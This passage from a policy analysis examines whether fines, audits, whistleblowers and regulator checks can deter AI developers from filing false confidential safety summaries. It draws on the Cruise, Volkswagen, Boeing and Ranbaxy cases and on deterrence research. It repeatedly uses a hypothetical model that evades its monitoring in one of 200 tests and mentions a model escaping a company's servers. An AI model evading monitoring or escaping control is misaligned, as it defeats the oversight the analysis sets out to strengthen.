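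Cruise had to report the crash within a day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The form called for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It omitted the dragging again from a required update about a week later, and first described it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

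NHTSA had asked for video of the crash, and Cruise sent the full recording at 1.40 pm on 3 October, about an hour before it filed the written report. The agency therefore already had evidence that the report was incomplete when Cruise filed it.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's findings with a California regulator (Cruise 2024). More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the whole video to NHTSA and answer questions, but the internet connection kept failing, and nobody told the officials what they had missed.

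A paralegal who did not know about the dragging then drafted the written report. A lawyer and the communications director had to approve it. Staff changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Before filing the update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident. One thought the paralegal was asking about the pedestrian's health and answered no, so the paralegal told NHTSA there were no updates.

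Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The admission was part of a deal that avoided a trial, so no court tested whether the omission was deliberate or the result of confusion, which was hard to tell even with 205,000 documents to read.

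The California agencies learned the facts less directly. A Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission on 3 October and said the taxi had stopped immediately on impact, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The commission asked for video two days later and received it on 19 October. Cruise employees said the commission had earlier declined an offer to see it.

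The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also met Cruise on 3 October. The department later said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but could not be certain which version the officials saw. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

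The public learned about the dragging through the press. Cruise had told reporters that the taxi stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and it chose not to correct this after it learned otherwise. City police, fire and transport officials had seen the full video, and on 6 October *Forbes* reported a local politician's allegation that the car had dragged the woman.

Three authorities fined Cruise. The utilities commission fined it $112,500, the most it could impose, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal (2024)). NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million, and the criminal fine was $500,000. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more, and the company has since ceased operations. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to the false account and how much to the crash and the cost of the technology.

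People outside Cruise knew some of the facts about this crash from the start. It happened on a city street, firefighters had to free the pedestrian from under the car, and several public bodies received the recording. By contrast, when an AI model evades its monitoring in an internal test, the only witnesses work for the company, and the only recording is a log on the company's servers.

### Researchers who tested the product

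Volkswagen's false certifications went undetected for longer because its engineers had designed the cars to pass the regulators' tests. Manufacturers must certify to the EPA that their cars meet emissions limits before selling them in the United States, and Volkswagen certified diesel models from 2008 onwards. The cars' software recognised the standard test, whose sequence of speeds is published, and turned the emissions controls fully on only while the test was running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

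Official testing did not catch Volkswagen's defeat devices. Manufacturers ran most of the checks on cars already in use, and the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) told Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither programme indicated a problem. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before cars went on sale, also missed the devices.

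The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had seen reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily in real use. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to use portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. In 2014 they reported that some Volkswagens far exceeded the limits, while a BMW met them. The BMW result made it harder to blame diesel technology in general.

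The researchers had found the discrepancy but not its cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen staff gave regulators data and presentations suggesting innocent mechanical faults. California officials tested the cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had installed the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It did so only after the agencies made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an adequate explanation, according to the EPA's violation notice that month.

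People inside Volkswagen had known about the software for years. In 2012, engineers told two senior managers about it because they suspected it was causing parts to fail. According to the indictment, the managers encouraged them to keep hiding it. The engineers later refined the software to recognise a test from the position of the steering wheel, and the company told regulators that the update improved durability and emissions.

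Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. These sums were separate from settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars themselves.

The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's co-operation or a copy of what it had told the EPA, because anyone could buy or rent a car and the emissions limit was published. Outsiders can test an AI model in a similar way once a developer releases it, but not if the developer uses it only in-house. The state AI laws also set no numerical limit to compare results with.

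### Two crashes

Boeing misled the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that helps decide what training pilots need. The 737 MAX had new software, known as MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first told the group that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. According to the charging documents, two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered in November 2016 that engineers had extended MCAS to low speeds, and did not tell the group. The FAA then removed MCAS from its report on pilot training. Prosecutors said in a statement quoted by Courthouse News that, because of the deception, American airlines' manuals and training materials also lacked information about MCAS.

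The public could read the FAA's report but not Boeing's exchanges with the officials who wrote it. A reader would have had no reason to wonder about a system the report did not mention.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. During the investigations, the evaluation group learned that Boeing had known about the changes to MCAS and withheld them (PubKGroup). That was about two years after the pilots' discovery. Aviation accident investigations are among the most thorough of any industry, but if neither aircraft had crashed, probably no one would have looked.

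In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021). The total included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of victims, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot. In November 2016 he had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four remaining counts of wire fraud. He was the main person accused of the fraud, which Boeing had already admitted when it accepted responsibility for its employees' acts.

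In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea agreement that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for Boeing paying or investing more than $1.1 billion, including an additional $445 million for the families (Fortune (2025)).

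O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but held that he had no authority to refuse it for that reason. The Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected the families' challenge in March and declined to rehear it in May. Boeing therefore has not been convicted over what it told the FAA, although it admitted the conduct in 2021.

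### A tip from inside

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how well its products lasted in storage. Companies test samples at fixed intervals, often months apart, to see whether a drug keeps its strength. When Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, it admitted giving the FDA false dates for some of these tests in annual reports from 2006 and 2007. According to the Justice Department's announcement, Ranbaxy had run some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and some on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart.

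Ranbaxy is the best match among the six cases for an internal-use summary, because both the report and the evidence against it were out of public view. Annual reports on a drug are confidential, and the false dates could be detected from laboratory records but not by examining a pill.

In 2004, Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, worked on an internal review that found fabricated data in drug applications to many countries. Senior executives saw the findings, but Thakur concluded that the company would not act on them. He resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August under a false name. The journalist Katherine Eban told the story in *Dirty Medicine* (2013).

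The government then took almost eight years to reach a settlement. Ranbaxy admitted to false annual reports that came after Thakur's first letter, so he cannot have been pointing to the particular dates in them. His tip was valuable because it gave investigators a reason to open the laboratory records and an idea of what to look for. Ranbaxy paid $500 million, with $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and the rest to settle civil claims.

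A tip of this kind depends on someone who knows enough to recognise the falsehood and is willing to report it. Thakur had seen the data from across the company because his job was to collect it. Many more people at Volkswagen knew about the software, but outsiders alerted the regulators.

### The company's own later words

Facebook unintentionally exposed its own false report to the European Commission. When it sought approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to their Facebook accounts automatically. It said this in two confidential filings, its merger notification and a reply to a request for information. The Commission cared because matching the accounts would let Facebook combine data from both services.

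In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. European Commission officials could compare this announcement with Facebook's statement to them in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts automatically. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it, and in May 2017 it fined the company €110 million. It did not reverse its approval of the merger, which had not depended on that statement alone.

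Facebook had to announce the change because it affected users. If it had matched the accounts quietly for some internal purpose, the Commission might never have had anything to compare with what Facebook had told it.

TikTok told Ofcom, the UK media regulator, that data it had submitted was wrong. Ofcom had required the data in 2023 for a report on how video platforms protect children. It covered Family Pairing, a feature that lets parents control a teenager's account. TikTok replied on 4 September and reported the error on 1 December, but did not supply accurate figures until 28 March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline. TikTok blamed an internal technical fault. In July 2024 Ofcom fined it £1.875 million and criticised its checks on the data and its delay in reporting the problem.

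Nothing suggests that TikTok meant to deceive, which is probably why it admitted its error. An honest company that discovers a mistake in a safety report may well do the same. A company that lied on purpose already knows its report is false, so self-correction will tend to reveal careless mistakes but not deliberate lies.

### Who usually uncovers corporate fraud

Six chosen cases can't show how often each kind of discovery happens. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the finance economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is more systematic. It covers 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The economists started with shareholder lawsuits and left out those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for trivial sums. They then read the history of each case to identify who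 first brought the fraud to light.

Dyck and colleagues found that no group dominated fraud detection. They credited employees with 17% of detections, the media with 13%, and regulators outside the financial markets, such as those overseeing energy or health care, with another 13%. Auditors accounted for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices fraud on investors, for 7%, so employees uncovered as many frauds as those two combined.

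The six cases fit this pattern fairly well. An employee exposed Ranbaxy, and researchers with no official role exposed Volkswagen. In all six cases, officials discovered the falsehood only when they had something to compare with the company's report, such as a video, a road test or a public announcement.

But the study measured fraud on investors, so it is only limited evidence about confidential submissions. A listed company publishes its accounts, so journalists, analysts and people betting against its shares can look for figures that don't add up, which they can't do with a document they have never seen. Auditors, the SEC, employees and industry regulators might still have access to the facts behind a confidential report, and together they made 47% of the detections. Most of the rest came from people who work largely from public information.

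Even 47% is a high estimate for the state AI laws. California dropped its requirement for independent audits, and without auditors the share falls to 37%. Some of the regulators' discoveries in the study probably also began with a news report or something an investor noticed. But journalists can still expose a secret report if an employee leaks it, so the media's share would not fall to zero. The figures can be used to identify which routes secrecy weakens, but not to estimate a detection rate for AI reports.

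### The false reports that nobody finds

The Boeing and Cruise cases do not establish that false reports usually come to light, because this account includes only cases that somebody exposed. If crashes revealed one false report in twenty and the other nineteen stayed hidden, every known case would still be one that a crash had revealed.

After NHTSA caught Cruise's failure to report the dragging, the company reviewed its earlier crash reports and had to add necessary details to four of them. Nobody had noticed these gaps before the review. They may have mattered little, since the four crashes were at low speed and caused no severe injuries.

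Emissions cheating also predates the Volkswagen scandal. Yacobucci lists cases going back to 1973, when the EPA accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of installing defeat devices. The list also includes seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998, but it can't show how many manufacturers cheated without being caught.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate the share of corporate fraud that goes undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When Andersen failed in 2002, its other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with investors and the press, examined the clients' accounts with unusual suspicion, so any fraud already under way was more likely to be discovered.

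The estimate compares former Andersen clients with similar companies that had other auditors. Suppose that, during this period, frauds came to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups to begin with, the true rate was at least 3%, and ordinary scrutiny exposed at most a third of frauds. The extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients presumably missed some frauds too, so the method gives an upper limit on the share normally caught.

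Dyck and colleagues concluded that only around one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large American public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The result depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If Andersen, which had a poor reputation after Enron, had attracted or tolerated worse clients, the comparison would exaggerate how much fraud goes unnoticed elsewhere. The researchers compared the two groups in earlier years and found little sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The estimate is also limited to a particular kind of fraud and a period more than twenty years ago.

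The one-third figure comes from companies that published audited accounts and had thousands of investors with a financial reason to read them. False confidential submissions would probably come to light less often, because fewer people could read them and fewer still could check them. However, a state agency receives reports from only a handful of large AI developers, so it could study each report closely and might catch more false statements. Nobody has measured the rate for AI, and confidentiality makes it difficult to measure.

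### When both the report and the facts are secret

The six companies hid different things. Cruise's and Boeing's accounts were partly or wholly private, but the crashes were public. Volkswagen hid its software in cars that anyone could buy. Ranbaxy was the only one to keep both the false statement and the evidence against it within the company and the regulator's files, and it took an insider to reveal the truth.

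The California developer whose model evaded monitoring in one of 200 tests would be in Ranbaxy's position if it told the state that none of the tests had found a problem. Several of the ways false reports have come to light in other industries would be unavailable or much more limited in its case.

Once the company released the model, outside researchers might reproduce the evasion and publish it, although the company could have retrained the model by then. The researchers would not know that their result contradicted the summary. Only an official who had read both could notice the contradiction, and that official would still have to establish what the company knew months earlier.

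An accident could prompt an investigation, as it did at Boeing. If a model escaped from one company's servers and damaged another's, the victim would have its own records and a strong reason to share them. But such an investigation would begin only after the harm that the reports are meant to prevent. Accidents are also an unreliable way to detect false reports, because a dangerous capability can go unnoticed for a long time if nothing triggers it.

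An AI company might publicly contradict what it told the regulator, as Facebook did. When the company released a model, an official could compare its transparency report with the earlier internal-use summaries. But the company writes both, so a careful one would make them agree.

Agencies could also compare the reports they receive. California's motor vehicle department said that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and from 2027 three states will receive summaries from many of the same developers. A developer that described the failed test to New York but omitted it in California would risk being caught. Comparing summaries would reveal inconsistencies, but a developer could send all three states the same false summary. The agencies would also have to share the summaries, which only New York's act expressly allows.

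Officials could ask for the underlying evidence, which is how NHTSA got the Cruise video before it had the report. NHTSA knew that there had been a crash and that the car's cameras would have filmed it. An agency told that all 200 tests were clean would have no particular event to ask about, so it would have to request logs routinely or choose some at random.

That leaves the company's employees. Someone on the safety team would know about the failed test without needing access to the product or waiting for an accident. But an engineer who never saw the summary would have no reason to suspect it was false. A tip would most likely come from one of the few people who saw both the test results and the final summary, and felt protected enough to speak.

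## Are the penalties large enough to deter a false report?

The less likely a company is to get caught, the larger the penalty must be to make lying a bad bet. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave economists their standard way of working out how large. He assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. For a false report, a simple version of the condition is that lying does not pay if

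*p × F > G*

where *G* is what the company gains from the lie, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that the government catches the company and makes it pay. The left side is the expected penalty.

Suppose an honest summary would lead the California developer whose model evaded its monitoring in one of 200 tests to delay the release for more testing, at a cost of $50 million. This figure and the others in the example are invented, but $50 million is plausible, since a company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about $55 million a day. If the company hides the test and pays California's maximum penalty of $1 million, it is still $49 million better off, so the penalty cannot deter it even if the state is certain to catch the lie.

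The European maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for the same company. The expected penalty would be $30 million if the company had a 5% chance of paying the fine and $60 million if it had a 10% chance, so the $50 million gain from lying would exceed the first but not the second. The company would break even at a chance of about 8% (50 ÷ 600).

| Penalty for a lie that gains $50 million | Amount | Chance of paying above which the lie stops paying |
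|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one false summary | $1 million | None; the company keeps $49 million |
| Maximums in California, New York and Illinois for the same lie in four quarterly summaries | $24 million | None; the company keeps $26 million |
| A federal criminal fine of twice the gain | $100 million | 50% |
| 3% of $20 billion in turnover | $600 million | About 8% |

These are maximum penalties, and authorities often impose less. If the European Commission typically fined companies a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $60 million and the break-even chance would rise to 83%. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of corporate frauds are detected. If false summaries were detected at the same rate and always penalized when detected, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to deter them.

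California's $1 million penalty could still deter smaller lies. If staff left out a result to save $200,000 of follow-up work, a 20% chance of paying the penalty would be enough to cancel out the saving. But the penalty gives a company little reason to check for mistakes. Suppose that checking a summary against the test logs costs $30,000, that one unchecked summary in ten contains a serious error, and that the state penalises one in ten of those. Skipping the check adds only $10,000 to the expected penalty, so skipping is cheaper. With a $600 million fine, it would add $6 million.

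Whether a fine deters a false report also depends on when the lie is discovered. The example assumes that the company keeps its $50 million, as it would if the lie was discovered after the release. If officials found the omitted test before the release and the company then had to delay anyway, it would gain nothing from the lie, and even a small fine would leave it worse off than if it had been honest.

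### Costs outside the formula

The threat of prison for the executive who approves a company's summary is probably the strongest deterrent to a deliberate lie, where it applies. The executive probably gets only a small part of the $50 million, perhaps as a bonus, and may find even a slight chance of prison unacceptable. But section 1001 does not normally cover a summary sent only to a state, and prosecutors must prove what the individual knew, which they failed to do in the case of Boeing's chief technical pilot.

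Damage to a company's reputation can also cost more than the fine, as it probably did for Cruise when it lost its permits. An AI developer that lied to a regulator could lose customers, government contracts or staff, but only if the lie became public. A state agency that found an error in a confidential summary could let the company correct it quietly.

A company that hides the same problem every quarter risks discovery each time. If the chance of discovery is 10% each quarter, independent of the other quarters, the chance of being caught at least once is 34% after a year and 57% after two. The company also has to keep its later summaries consistent with the first one. A company that plans to hide a problem for only six weeks, until a release, runs much less risk.

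Daily penalties also grow with time. At $1 million a day, the rate in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a penalty would exceed a $50 million gain on the 51st day. But if the company had a 10% chance of paying, the false statement would have to stand for more than 500 days before the expected penalty exceeded that gain. The bill's main ban also does not cover internal-use summaries.

Investigations are expensive even for companies that win, but the legal costs deter lying only to the extent that liars face more investigations than honest companies do. If an agency picked summaries to investigate at random, it would impose the same costs on both.

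The chance of paying is also lower than the chance of discovery, because the state has to prove its case. If officials have a 20% chance of noticing that something is missing and then a 40% chance of defeating the company's good-faith defence, the company has an 8% chance of paying. That is slightly below the break-even point even for the $600 million fine. Delay also weakens the deterrent. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty eight years after an employee's tip. For a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $600 million fine due in eight years is equivalent to about $280 million today, which raises the break-even chance from just over 8% to 18%.

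### Why a bigger fine might lead to fewer checks

So far this section has treated the chance of discovery as fixed, but officials decide how often to check, and they may check less if they think companies are honest. Game theorists model this problem as the inspection game. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a simple version with one inspector and one person who might offend.

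Applied to a confidential summary, the game has no settled outcome in which either side always does the same thing. If the agency never checks, the company lies. If the company always lies, the agency checks every summary. If the agency always checks, the company tells the truth, and the agency then has no reason to spend money on checking. The only stable outcome is for each side to be unpredictable, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour:

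- the company lies with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by what catching a lie is worth to the agency
- the agency checks with a probability equal to the company's gain from lying divided by the penalty.

Suppose a check costs the agency $200,000 and always reveals a lie, and catching a lie is worth $2 million to it. The company would then lie in 10% of its summaries. If lying gains the company $50 million and the penalty is $600 million, the agency would check about 8% of the summaries. If it checked any less often, the company would do best to lie every time.

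If the legislature doubles the penalty to $1.2 billion, the agency needs to check only about 4% of summaries to make lying unattractive. It therefore checks half as many, and the company still lies in 10% of summaries. In this model, larger penalties save the agency money but do not make companies more honest, whereas halving the cost of a check would halve the rate of lying. The model also requires the penalty to exceed the gain from lying. Under a $1 million cap, a company with $50 million at stake would lie every time, and checks would detect the lies but not deter them.

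Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction at the University of Leipzig with 196 people over 30 rounds. In each group of four, two people could steal money from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to find out whether that person had stolen. A theft gained the thief five points. The fine for a detected theft was six points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and which fine came first varied by session. Under the theory, people would steal half the time at either fine, while inspectors would check 83% of the time at the low fine and 20% at the high one.

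In the experiment, the higher fine reduced both inspections and theft, with a stronger effect on theft. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment works because people don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes. The result supports larger penalties, but the participants were individuals playing for small sums, and a company with a legal department and $50 million at stake might reason more strategically.

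An agency can escape the stalemate by committing to an inspection strategy in advance. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), discusses an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. In the example above, if the agency credibly promised to check a random 10% of summaries, a $600 million penalty would make any lie worth $50 million unprofitable. Keeping the promise is difficult once every summary seems honest and the checks look like a waste of money.

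The legislature may not be able to tell whether the agency has kept a commitment to check companies' reports. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. A low number could mean that few people offend or that the agent barely looks. In that model, a higher expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because the authority can't get the agent to monitor as much. California's legislature is in a similar position, since the state does not have to report how many internal-use summaries its officials have questioned.

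### Making it cheaper to tell the truth

A government can also discourage lying by reducing what an honest company loses. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991) models a system in which someone who has caused harm can either report it and pay a fixed sum, or keep quiet and risk a larger penalty. People will report if the fixed sum is no more than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. If a polluter has a 10% chance of paying a $100 million penalty, it should be willing to pay up to $10 million to report the harm.

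The discount does not encourage pollution as long as the charge stays close to $10 million, because that is what the polluter could expect to pay anyway. The government saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who confess. People who dislike risk also benefit from swapping an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

Kaplow and Shavell also concluded that the penalty for lying should be as high as possible, with no extra penalty for those who tell the truth, and that officials should most often examine those who report having done no harm. For an AI regulator, that would mean looking hardest at the summaries that found no material risk. Questioning only the companies that admitted to problems would reward silence, but an agency may be tempted to do it because a summary that mentions a failed test gives officials something to ask about.

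The theory needs some adjustment for AI developers, because a worrying test result is not an offence and the states do not penalize a company for reporting one. In the example, honesty costs the developer $50 million because it delays the release. If the developer's framework allowed it to release the model on time with extra monitoring while engineers investigated the test, honesty might cost only $10 million. A 2% chance of a $600 million fine would then deter the lie, but the same chance of a $1 million fine still would not. But releasing the model on time could be dangerous, since safety may require the delay.

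Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme makes everyone report truthfully, which no real regulator can expect. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) examines schemes that are too inflexible to make everyone truthful, and concludes that allowing self-reports and penalising the lies that officials detect can still improve behaviour. A penalty for false summaries may therefore be worthwhile even if some companies still lie.

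### Tests on Danish taxpayers and Norwegian importers

A large field experiment in Denmark and a much smaller one in Norway tested how honestly people and firms report to government, and how checks affect their behaviour.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

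The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as self-employment earnings. Different penalties probably don't explain this, because the same tax system covers both kinds of income. The obvious difference is that a taxpayer who understates a salary contradicts a figure the authority already holds. An internal-use summary is like self-employment income because the state usually has no second account of the tests.

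Threats of an audit had less effect than the formula might suggest. The letters gave the chance of an audit as either 50% or 100%, but *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes the increase in reported income as surprisingly small. An audit the year before raised reported income by only about 1%. Some taxpayers may have had nothing to correct, and others may have expected the auditors to miss cash payments.

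Telle's own experiment, with Norway's environmental protection agency, is closer to an AI developer's situation because it concerned companies reporting on their own compliance. The agency had just begun to enforce rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys and electronics. It had a list of 1,975 firms that imported manufactured goods from Asia, but knew little about how well they complied. It therefore chose firms at random for either a self-audit, in which the firm filled in a form and posted it back, or an on-site audit, in which an official visited the firm and filled in the same form.

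Officials then read each form and decided whether it revealed a violation. Across 534 audits between 2007 and 2010, they found at least one violation at 54% of the firms they visited but at only 30% of the firms that audited themselves. The agency had assigned the audits at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of violations. This implies that self-audits missed at least four in ten of the firms where a visit would have found a violation.

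The gap does not prove that the firms lied. Some may not have understood the rules or known what was in their products, and visits may have revealed different kinds of violation. The agency also did not record how serious the violations were. An AI developer knows its own tests far better than an importer knows the chemistry of a toy, so it has less excuse for leaving something out. But it can also more easily dispute what the results mean.

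Before the audits began, the agency sent some of the firms a letter warning that it would carry out many more audits and could report serious violations to the police. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that received the letter and 33% of those that did not. There is no sign that the letter reduced violations, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

An actual audit did change behaviour. Among firms that were not audited the year before, 41% had a violation, compared with 26% of those that were. A visit reduced the violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12. Telle suggests that an audit may teach a firm what the rules require, as well as making it expect another inspection.

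The agency's leniency may explain why the letter failed. The maximum penalty for environmental crimes in Norway was 15 years in prison, but the agency normally responded to a violation with a warning and punished only firms that then failed to correct it. A firm that expects a second chance has little reason to comply until an inspector arrives, and some reason to stay ignorant of the rules. The same could happen with internal-use summaries if state officials let companies amend false ones without penalty.

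Norwegian firms did respond to penalties they expected to face. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) found that firms commonly committed minor violations, which the authorities treated leniently, but less often committed serious ones, for which punishment was a more credible threat. This fits Becker's formula, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment, because firms may avoid serious violations for other reasons, such as fear of causing an accident.

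Recorded compliance can also improve without reducing the harm. In an earlier paper, Telle found that a greater risk of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions. An AI developer under pressure to file accurate summaries might similarly run fewer tests that could embarrass it. Officials would then learn less from its summaries, even though they were true.

### The size of the fine and the chance of being caught

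In Becker's formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of incurring it. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the chance of conviction affects crime more than a change in the punishment. The Danish and Norwegian experiments cannot show which has the larger effect, because neither varied the size of the penalty.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, separated the two in an online experiment with 675 people in Germany. In each group of three, one person could take about €9 that would otherwise go to the Red Cross. The others controlled enforcement, which in most versions of the game included choosing the fine as well as the chance of detection. The potential taker saw the fine but not the chance of detection, which ranged from 25% to 85%. A taker who got caught lost the money and paid the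 fine.

Whether it was profitable to take the donation depended heavily on the size of the fine. With the lowest fine, someone who cared only about money and did not mind risk should have taken it even at an 85% chance of detection. With the highest fine, that person should have taken it only if the chance was no more than 44%.

When people rather than a computer chose the fines, enforcers who imposed higher fines also tended to monitor more closely. The potential takers did not anticipate this and, on average, guessed much the same chance of detection whatever the fine. A higher fine still raises the expected penalty, because the same chance applies to a larger sum, but it does not also convince people that they are more likely to be caught.

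Confidential reporting is more like this game than the one in Leipzig, where participants learned after every round whether their inspector had checked. An AI company can read the maximum fine in the statute but may have little idea how closely officials examine its summaries. If a legislature raised the fine without mentioning checks, companies might keep assuming that nobody checks. An agency that visited developers and asked for their logs would give companies better evidence that it checks, as the Norwegian audits did.

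The participants in these experiments were all individuals, and the sums were trivial, so the results don't show how much a company would change its reports if the penalty rose from $1 million to $600 million. But a fine smaller than the gain from a false report cannot deter a company that cares only about money.

### When inspectors cannot measure the truth

Officials reading an AI developer's summary have no agreed method for measuring the risk of losing control of a model, so they may penalise an honest company or clear a dishonest one. Tax and environmental inspectors, by contrast, can usually check a report against evidence, such as a bank statement showing what someone earned or a laboratory measurement of the lead in a toy.

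Kaplow and Shavell modeled how deterrence weakens when enforcers miss violators or wrongly penalize the innocent, and the same reasoning applies to false reports. A penalty deters lying only to the extent that liars can expect to pay more than honest companies do. Suppose an agency examines half of all summaries and the penalty is $600 million. If its experts catch 60% of the liars they examine and wrongly accuse 10% of the honest companies, a liar can expect to pay $180 million and an honest company $30 million. The difference of $150 million is enough to deter a lie that would gain the company $50 million.

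If the experts were no better than a coin toss, liars and honest companies would both expect to pay $150 million, so no fine, however large, could deter lying. The good-faith exception would protect many honest companies from wrongful penalties, but it would also let off some liars whose explanations officials could not disprove.

Conclusions such as "no material risk" are the hardest to check. Other claims in a summary can be checked against records, much like a salary or a laboratory result. An official with the logs can count how many tests the company ran and how many the model failed, and dated records show whether anyone investigated the failures before the summary went out. A large fine could deter lies about those facts if officials regularly asked for the records.

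The Danish and Norwegian authorities had thousands of people and firms to watch, whereas an AI regulator with enough expert staff could examine every summary. But even if it did, a $50 million lie would still be profitable under a $1 million cap unless the agency found it before the release.

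## Who can check a report that the public never sees?

A false internal-use summary is discovered only if somebody compares it with what happened inside the company. Four groups might make that comparison: government officials, auditors, the company's employees, and outside evaluators whom the company lets in.

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents on request, and the model itself | EU budget | May not be able to test a model that a company uses only in-house |
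| State officials | The summary, plus anything the company volunteers or the Attorney General subpoenas | Taxpayers; in Illinois, a levy on large developers | No express power in the AI laws to demand test logs |
| Auditors (Illinois, from 2028) | All materials they reasonably need | The developer | The developer chooses them |
| Employees | Their own work, and sometimes the summary | Nobody rewards a tip | Few see both the tests and the summary, and speaking up is risky |
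| Outside evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Mostly donors | The developer can narrow the work or withhold the evidence |

### What officials can demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and test a model itself under Article 92. For those tests, it may request access to the model's API or source code and appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. If the developer whose model evaded its monitoring in one of 200 tests had reported to the Commission, the Commission's AI Office could have rerun the test instead of trusting the company's log.

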